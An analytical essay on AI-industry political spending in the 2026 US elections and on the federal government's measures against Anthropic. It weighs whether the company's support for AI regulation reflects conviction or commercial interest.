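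In April the company registered AnthroPAC, which gives to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it voluntarily, and federal law caps each person's contributions at $5,000 a year (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026). Many large corporations have a PAC, which is a normal way to get meetings with legislators, so having one is weak evidence of a company's attitude to regulation.

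Not all the personal giving supported AI safeguards. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC. *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) links Brown's recent Republican giving to Anthropic's efforts to win over the Trump administration.

### Leading the Future

The main group on the other side is Leading the Future, a super PAC network that started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules that overrides state AI laws. Like Public First, it has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million.

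In April, the network announced that it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The filings collected in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* show only about $76 million from outside donors. The rest may be pledges or money given to Build American AI, the network's own 501(c)(4), which does not have to disclose its donors. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that Brockman withdrew one large pledge, a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

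OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms and that Brockman gave in a personal capacity. Similarly, Anthropic's chief executive and staff gave to a super PAC while the company did not. But the Brockmans gave 25 times as much as Amodei, and OpenAI has made no known gift to the policy side comparable to Anthropic's $40 million.

Leading the Future's super PACs name their donors, but the watchdog Campaign Legal Center accuses them of hiding where the money goes. In its complaint to the Federal Election Commission, *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), the group alleged that Think Big and American Mission had paid their suppliers through shell companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept later found that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations.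 Public First's super PACs face no such accusation, but most of their money comes from donors who cannot be identified.

Meta has set up its own political committees, one for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for elections in other states. Counts of spending on Congress exclude this money, although bills like SB 53 pass in state legislatures.

### What lobbying disclosures add

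Federal lobbying reports show that the largest technology companies far outspend Anthropic. Meta reported $19.8 million and Google's parent, Alphabet, $12.3 million for the first three quarters of 2025, according to OpenSecrets, an average of $6.6 million and $4.1 million a quarter. Anthropic reported $1.97 million for the second quarter of 2026. The Stochastic Parrot puts that figure at $2.89 million by adding the reports of outside firms that lobbied for the company. The lower figure is safer because a company's own report normally includes what it pays such firms, so adding their reports counts some money twice.

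These figures are weak evidence of who opposes AI rules. Meta and Alphabet also lobby on competition law, privacy, taxes and advertising, and a federal report lists the issues and bills a company discussed but not what the company asked for. California's reports have the same limitation, so a company that spent $1 million supporting SB 53 would file much the same report as one that spent $1 million trying to weaken it.

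### Why the published totals differ

Articles about AI money in the 2026 elections give totals from about $50 million to more than $180 million. The figures are compatible, because they count different things:

- Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counts $50.7 million that the Leading the Future and Public First networks spent on congressional primaries.
- Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives $79 million, which is what AI super PACs spent on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle.
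- Curi gives $48 million, spent by AI safety groups and individual donors by mid-October.
- Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors *gave* to super PACs and non-profits, whether or not the groups had spent it on elections.

The last figure includes money from both Anthropic and Leading the Future's donors, as parts of the same industry. This makes sense for Campaign Legal Center's complaint that a few rich companies and people can drown out everybody else. But the figure is misleading as a measure of opposition to regulation, because some of the money came from people asking for more regulation.

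The $79 million figure is the best measure of direct election spending. Leading the Future spent at least $37.3 million of it, and Public First's super PACs spent about $26.4 million. The two groups are closer in spending than in fundraising because Leading the Future left a large part of its money unspent.

### The New York 12th District primary

The two networks' most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, in which Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. Jobs and Democracy spent $15.03 million supporting Bores, and Think Big spent $8.16 million opposing him, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Sledge gives a lower combined figure of $21.3 million, apparently based on earlier filings.

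Public First had put 57% of its super PACs' election spending into one race and lost it, despite outspending its opponent almost two to one. This is a poor result for the group, but it doesn't show that voters rejected AI regulation, since Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. It also doesn't show that Leading the Future's attacks worked. Endorsements, local ties and many other issues influence a primary with several candidates, and we can't separate their effects from those of the ads by looking at a single race.

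Leading the Future's more important aim may have been to frighten other legislators. A state senator who sees $8 million spent attacking a candidate who co-wrote an AI bill might decide to write a bill about something else. If so, Public First's $15 million had some value even in defeat, because it showed legislators that they would have support if they were attacked. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI," though as the losing candidate he had reason to want to believe that.

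The attacks brought in money for the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. He said he did not want "a very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" to silence politicians. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days around the end of the primary campaign, which its organizers credited to a backlash against its opponents. The organizers had an interest in saying so, but the donors Curi interviewed gave the same reason.

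### The November midterms

After the primaries, the networks largely avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Backing a candidate who is certain to win does not change who sits in Congress, but it may make the legislator grateful.

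The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, through two of its super PACs, to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Public First called the midterms "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts."

That claim overstates the role of AI politics. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress, taking at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts. They won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. If a national swing takes eight percentage points off every Republican's margin (an illustrative figure), a candidate who would have won by five loses by three, regardless of which super PAC bought the ads. Stan notes that most Republicans backed by either network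 in the closest races lost, as one would expect if the party label mattered much more than the money.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more voters said the same of the cost of living, government corruption and other issues. Many voters may also have been thinking of data centers near their homes, which have nothing to do with safety frameworks or audits. On election day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

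Measuring the money's effect would require comparing candidates who received it with similar candidates of the same party who did not. Until someone does that, there is no clear evidence that either network changed the makeup of Congress. Hashim still thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely, but because of the Democratic majority, which the party would almost certainly have won without either network.

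### Who else pays, and how independent the group is

Anthropic is the only publicly identifiable donor to the non-profit Public First Action. By June, it had supplied at most a quarter of the group's money. Its second gift brought its contributions to $40 million of a total above $100 million, raising its share to as much as 40%. The share is lower if other donors have kept giving.

Donors who gave directly to the super PACs are easier to trace. Besides Anthropic's staff, they include a Google DeepMind engineer who gave $250,000 and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000. Cohen told Transformer that Leading the Future "in particular" had motivated his gift.

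Some of this money is less independent of Anthropic than it looks. An employee who gives $1 million usually has that much because the company's shares are so valuable. Curi also notes that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that has funded AI safety groups for years, has close ties to many AI executives, especially at Anthropic. A donor with such ties can still disagree with the company. But if Anthropic's value collapsed, or its staff and friends all came to think a certain rule was a mistake, several sources of money for stricter rules could disappear at the same time.

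A group that receives up to 40% of its money from one company has a strong reason not to anger it. Public First Action's position on federal preemption is a good test of its independence. When Anthropic announced its first gift, it said the group opposed overriding state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. Eight months later, Anthropic's leaked federal draft proposed overriding state laws, and several safety advocates publicly criticized what it offered in return. It is not clear whether Public First Action did. A public objection would have been strong evidence of independence, but silence would be weaker evidence against it, because a group on good terms with a company may get further by complaining in private.

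Other groups have less reason to avoid criticizing AI developers. Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers support, has raised $11.7 million through its super PAC and non-profit and has been willing to oppose some Democrats. A group that takes no money from a developer can attack that developer's bill without risking its budget, though it may still hesitate if its donors work for the company.

Anthropic, itself a developer, has paid for a substantial part of a national campaign for AI safeguards, so the claim in the second half of the weak version, that other people must pay for all of it, is too broad. In February, the policies its money supported went somewhat further than SB 53, and by July Anthropic was using the announcement of a gift to call for a power to block dangerous models.

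But other people had to pay for the election campaign, because Anthropic's terms kept its money from being used for that. The ban on contributions by federal contractors would stop many developers from doing more in federal races even if they wanted to. Others would also have to pay for any campaign against a position Anthropic holds, such as its past resistance to letting an official stop a release without first going to court. Donors who want stricter rules than Anthropic does should therefore not treat its $40 million as a substitute for their own money, and should ask any group that receives it what they would do if Anthropic opposed a bill the group supported.

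## The hostile response from the White House and rival firms

Anthropic's support for state AI laws antagonized some of President Trump's advisers, and in 2026 the federal government took measures against the company that threatened billions of dollars in sales. The most damaging measures followed a dispute about military use of Claude, and little evidence connects them to SB 53. The threatened losses are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic backed regulation out of conviction rather than commercial interest.

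### Jack Clark's essay and David Sacks's reply

In October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech about his fear of AI. He compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark are real creatures. He wrote that developers did not fully understand the systems they were building, which were starting to help design their successors. His policy advice was mild by comparison. He argued that the public should force AI companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems, among other things. But he also predicted that a crisis would give policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things," and a suspicious reader could interpret that prediction as a plan.

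Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X the next day. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

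Anthropic was not principally responsible for state regulation in 2025. Wiener had introduced SB 53 eight months before the company endorsed it, and Clark had criticized New York's RAISE Act. The accusation fits 2026 somewhat better, when Anthropic was backing stricter bills in Illinois and Massachusetts.

Clark called the attack "perplexing," according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects and had backed SB 53 only because Congress was slow. He also hoped that simple disclosure rules would help AI avoid the kind of restrictive regulation that he thought had held back nuclear power. This hope is close to backing a mild law to avoid a strict one, although someone sincerely worried about safety could share it.

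A week later, Amodei (2025) replied at length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He listed the company's work for the government and argued that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers. He added that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million and had proposed an early version of it.

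Asking for the exemption would be better evidence against capture than accepting it, but Amodei is the only source for the claim about the early version. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* took him to mean that Anthropic withheld its support until the exemption was in the bill, which would also count against capture.

Within a week, the dispute had shifted from disclosure rules to party loyalty. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys," though he praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI in the same post. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) notes that his firm, Greylock, had invested in Anthropic. Sacks replied by accusing Hoffman of funding "dirty tricks" against Trump. He also accused Anthropic of trying to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states.

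### The attempts to stop state AI laws

The underlying dispute was whether states should regulate AI at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei argued in the *New York Times* in June that the provision would block state laws without putting any federal rule in their place. The Senate removed it in July.

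Anthropic and Sacks both said they preferred one national standard to a patchwork of state laws, but they disagreed about what should happen until Congress passed one. Banning state laws would leave developers with no binding safety rules, and so with little reason to help Congress write any. State laws would give developers a reason to want a federal bill, but could also impose conflicting requirements.

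Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. He was right that California's rules tend to spread. New York and Illinois passed laws that resemble SB 53, and people anywhere can read the safety frameworks that companies publish for California. But Congress could have prevented this by passing its own law.

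Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to attach a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, but gave up. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them. It also called for a proposal for federal legislation to override state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned.

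Just before the order, Amodei tried to ease tensions. On 4 December he met administration officials and senators from both parties, as Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*. Anthropic evidently wanted good relations with the White House, but it did not withdraw its support for SB 53 to get them.

### The "DMV for AI" and the exemptions in the bills

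The argument resumed in August 2026. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker claimed he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense." Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, describes what followed. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks answered that an AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI," a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He argued that models would wait in line for approval while China raced ahead.

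SB 53, the Illinois law, the Massachusetts proposal and Anthropic's draft federal bill mostly support Amodei's position on smaller competitors, because all four share a $500 million revenue threshold. A start-up below that threshold gains a small advantage whenever a larger rival has to pay for an audit.

His claim about slowing down frontier companies is much less accurate for the laws now in force. SB 53 costs almost nothing for a company whose annualized sales, Kahn reports, had reached $65 billion. The proposals that would slow Anthropic down, such as giving the government power to block models, have not passed.

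Sacks's comparison describes the blocking power that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 fairly well, but not SB 53, under which nobody waits for permission. A queue for testing could also hurt small companies more than large ones. If qualified testers could handle 20 models a year and developers submitted 30, a large company with several models on sale could wait, but a start-up with a single product might run out of money. A computing threshold would protect such a start-up only until it trained a model large enough to compete at the frontier. For Amodei's promise to hold, legislators who adopted the June framework would therefore need to add a revenue exemption or ensure there were enough testers.

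Kahn answers Sacks by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, which shows that regulation and competition can coexist. But opening a restaurant doesn't cost billions of dollars, so the example is weak evidence that a new AI developer could survive regulation.

The charge of regulatory capture is stronger when it concerns freely downloadable models. In July Sacks argued that treating Chinese open models as stolen property would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" (ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). He pointed out that two American start-ups, Cursor and Thinking Machines, had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. That month Anthropic was asking for action against companies that train models on a competitor's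 outputs. If such action made Kimi legally risky to use, an exemption from SB 53 would not help Cursor. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models, but he has a commercial interest in limiting those models, and he has no such interest in SB 53.

*Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) makes the related argument that Anthropic's finances depend on AI remaining an effective oligopoly unless the company's revenue keeps accelerating. This is a good reason to examine any rule Anthropic supports that would restrict low-cost rivals, but it doesn't explain well why the company would support a disclosure law that exempts most of them.

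### Rivals, investors and the subpoenas

Some of the most hostile comments from the industry came from people with other reasons to dislike Anthropic. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused him of thinking AI so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic was lobbying at the time to restrict Nvidia's sales to China, which Amodei later compared to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Despite the quarrel, Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

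That same month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by an Anthropic report on cyberattacks that people seeking regulatory capture were playing him. LeCun has long championed open models, and he thought such reports would help regulate them out of existence. Musk agreed in one word with Sacks's attack on Hoffman. Musk had endorsed the stricter SB 1047, so his hostility can't have come simply from Anthropic's support for state regulation.

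Investors did not always object to government control of AI, either. Andreessen Horowitz's founders help fund Leading the Future, which campaigns for light regulation. But when the Trump administration forced two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026, some venture capitalists cheered, according to the Techdirt writer Mike Masnick, even though they had warned that President Biden would do such a thing.

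OpenAI's conduct toward supporters of SB 53 was more aggressive than anything it said about Anthropic. In August 2025, while the bill was before the legislature, a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, as he sat down to dinner. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, as well as the Midas Project and its founder, Tyler Johnston. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI wanted Calvin's private communications about SB 53. According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, the request also covered the bill's "potential impact on OpenAI."

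OpenAI said it was defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with a commercial competitor. He described subpoenas as a normal way to gather information. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics.

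A question about Musk's funding was reasonable after Encode took his side in court. Kwon's explanation accounts much less well for the request about SB 53, because the lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, and Encode's lobbying on a safety bill had little to do with that. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

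Encode refused to hand over documents, and Goldman reports that OpenAI did not pursue the matter. A lawyer who worked for free saved the group thousands of dollars or more. Legal costs of that size were a serious threat to an organization with three full-time employees, but Anthropic could have paid them easily. If willingness to accept hostility is evidence of conviction, the evidence is stronger for Encode than for Anthropic.

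### The Pentagon dispute

The government's measures against Anthropic in 2026, which grew out of a contract dispute, were far more serious than anything its rivals had done. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons and that surveillance law was written without AI's capabilities in mind.

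The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and later rulings give this sequence:

- 24 February: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. Otherwise, he will designate it a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to compel its cooperation.
- 26 February: Amodei refuses publicly.
- 27 February: Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth bars military contractors from doing any business with the company.
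- 3 March: Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems.
- 26 March: Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks these measures.
- 27 August: Lin rules that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.
- 25 September: A different court upholds a separate designation that the Pentagon had made under another law.

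Lin found the sabotage theory hard to believe. Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security. The day after it was made, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close."

The D.C. Circuit appeals court took a different view in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), where two judges upheld the other designation and one dissented. The majority found "ample support" for the decision, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

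Thayer (2026) defends the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a military supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but it does not explain why a company that makes army uniforms should have to stop using Claude for its accounting.

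### The June export-control order

In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for a different reason. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June as a safer version of Mythos, which it considered too dangerous for the public because of its hacking abilities. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on a call with White House officials about something else, and that the officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary.

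The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then required government approval before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that night. They returned on 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare.

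Officials had security concerns before Amazon's discovery. Anthropic had agreed with the government on a list of 111 additional organizations that could use Mythos, then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for export controls before Fable came out.

Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that users could get the same results from other available models. Jassy had also told the Treasury Secretary that he was worried about every frontier model, not just Anthropic's. The government still restricted only Anthropic, perhaps because of the earlier hostility, or perhaps because no other company had warned officials so insistently that its own model was too dangerous to release. According to Lawfare's analysis, OpenAI later limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's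 request, which suggests that the administration was not concerned only about a company it disliked.

### Whether support for regulation explains the government's measures

Amodei thought Anthropic's support for AI regulation was one reason for the administration's hostility, at least on the day Trump acted. In a memo to employees on 27 February, he wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because the company had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise." Tangermann's *Dario Amodei Says Trump Is Mad* quotes further reasons from the memo, including that "we have supported AI regulation, which is against their agenda." Amodei also listed the company's honesty about job losses and its refusal to give up its limits on military use.

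Amodei wrote the memo within hours of the ban, and every reason it lists makes the company look good, though a private memo may still be more candid than a press release. After it leaked, he apologized and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views," according to American Bazaar. The leak may have prolonged the dispute, since Semafor reported that the White House had been looking for a way to de-escalate before the memo appeared.

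The passages that Lin quotes from the government's February and March documents do not mention SB 53 or AI regulation. Trump accused a "radical left, woke company" of trying to force its terms of service on the military. Hegseth complained of arrogance and of the company seeking a veto over military operations. Michael's four-page memo justifying the designation cited the contract terms, the company's hostility in the press and an Anthropic executive's questions about one operation. Lin concluded that the government was punishing speech, but the speech was Amodei's public criticism of the Pentagon's position on surveillance and weapons.

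Government lawyers argued that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and that officials acted only when it refused the new contract. The lawyers had a reason to argue this, since admitting to punishment for policy advocacy would have lost them the case, but the dates support them. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, just after the fight over the state moratorium. When Sacks denied in October that he was targeting the company, he noted that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. The government imposed no sanction for more than four months after his attack.

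OpenAI's treatment also supports Amodei's case less than it first appears to. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*, and its president had given $25 million to a Trump super PAC. If the two companies had insisted on the same limits, politics would be the obvious explanation for the difference. But Amodei dismissed OpenAI's protections as "safety theater" in his memo. If he was right, the Pentagon punished the company that really refused its terms and rewarded the one that didn't, which would explain the difference without donations or regulation.

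Anthropic's support for regulation may still have made the punishment harsher. Hegseth mocked the company for the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety, and in October Krishnan had applied the effective altruism label to the people behind state AI laws. Officials who already saw Anthropic as a political opponent may have been more willing to make an example of it than to change suppliers quietly. This is plausible, but no public document shows it. The case that support for regulation led to the June order is even weaker, because the documents point to security concerns.

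### What the hostility cost Anthropic

Anthropic told the court that the February measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and eliminate at least half of its military-related sales. More than a hundred business customers told it they had fears or doubts, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic supplied these figures when it had to prove harm, but the appeals court agreed in April that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

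Anthropic's annual sales pace still rose from $7 billion in October 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026 and $65 billion by August, largely because of demand for its coding tools. If "multiple billions" meant $3 billion, for example, the loss would be less than 5% of a year's sales at the August pace. This growth shows that Anthropic could afford the financial damage, but not that the hostility was harmless, because Lin's injunction prevented some of the damage and sales might have grown even faster without the dispute.

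The dispute also brought Anthropic some goodwill. Supporters wrote messages in chalk outside its headquarters, and many users turned against OpenAI for taking the Pentagon's deal. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that its stand impressed the people it would most like to hire. CCIA's *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026) objected to the appeals court's decision, even though the trade group had opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. Nobody has measured what this goodwill was worth in sales or recruitment. Both the goodwill and the losses came from Anthropic's position on military use, so neither shows what it gained or lost by endorsing SB 53.

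A hostile response is evidence of a company's conviction only if the company could have foreseen it. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it could reasonably expect criticism from the White House. It had just opposed the moratorium, and *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) says that Sacks's frustration had been building for months. Three weeks before Sacks's post, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* (Crouse, 2025) had described the company's public distance from Trump. But the government had never called an American company a supply chain risk or used export controls to pull an AI model off the market, so Anthropic had little reason to expect either.

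Even a small chance of severe retaliation would have mattered more than the cost of complying with the law. If Anthropic had thought endorsing SB 53 carried a 1% chance of a $3 billion loss, the expected cost would have been $30 million, six times a generous estimate of annual compliance costs. That makes the endorsement a somewhat better signal than the text of the law suggests, but still not a strong one. The $30 million was about 0.4% of the company's annual sales at the time, and a reputation for responsibility could easily have earned that much back.

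The refusal on 26 February is far better evidence of conviction, because Hegseth had told Anthropic two days earlier what he would do if it refused. Amodei gave up a large contract and risked much more to keep two limits on how the military could use Claude. This makes it harder to believe that the company always puts revenue first. But a company can have firm principles about weapons and surveillance and still prefer weak rules for itself. Keeping those limits also let Anthropic keep deciding how Claude is used, whereas a binding rule would give some of its decisions to the state.

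Anthropic's support for regulation after October 2025 is better evidence of its attitude to binding rules than its endorsement of SB 53. By then it knew that the White House would treat such support as hostile, and after February it knew how far the administration would go against a company it disliked. Anthropic still backed audits in Illinois, proposed a federal blocking power and supported outside evaluations in Massachusetts. If it had backed SB 53 only for good publicity, it would have had strong reasons to go quiet. The main evidence on the other side is the draft bill Anthropic showed congressional offices in the autumn of 2026, which would have overridden the state laws that Sacks had complained about.
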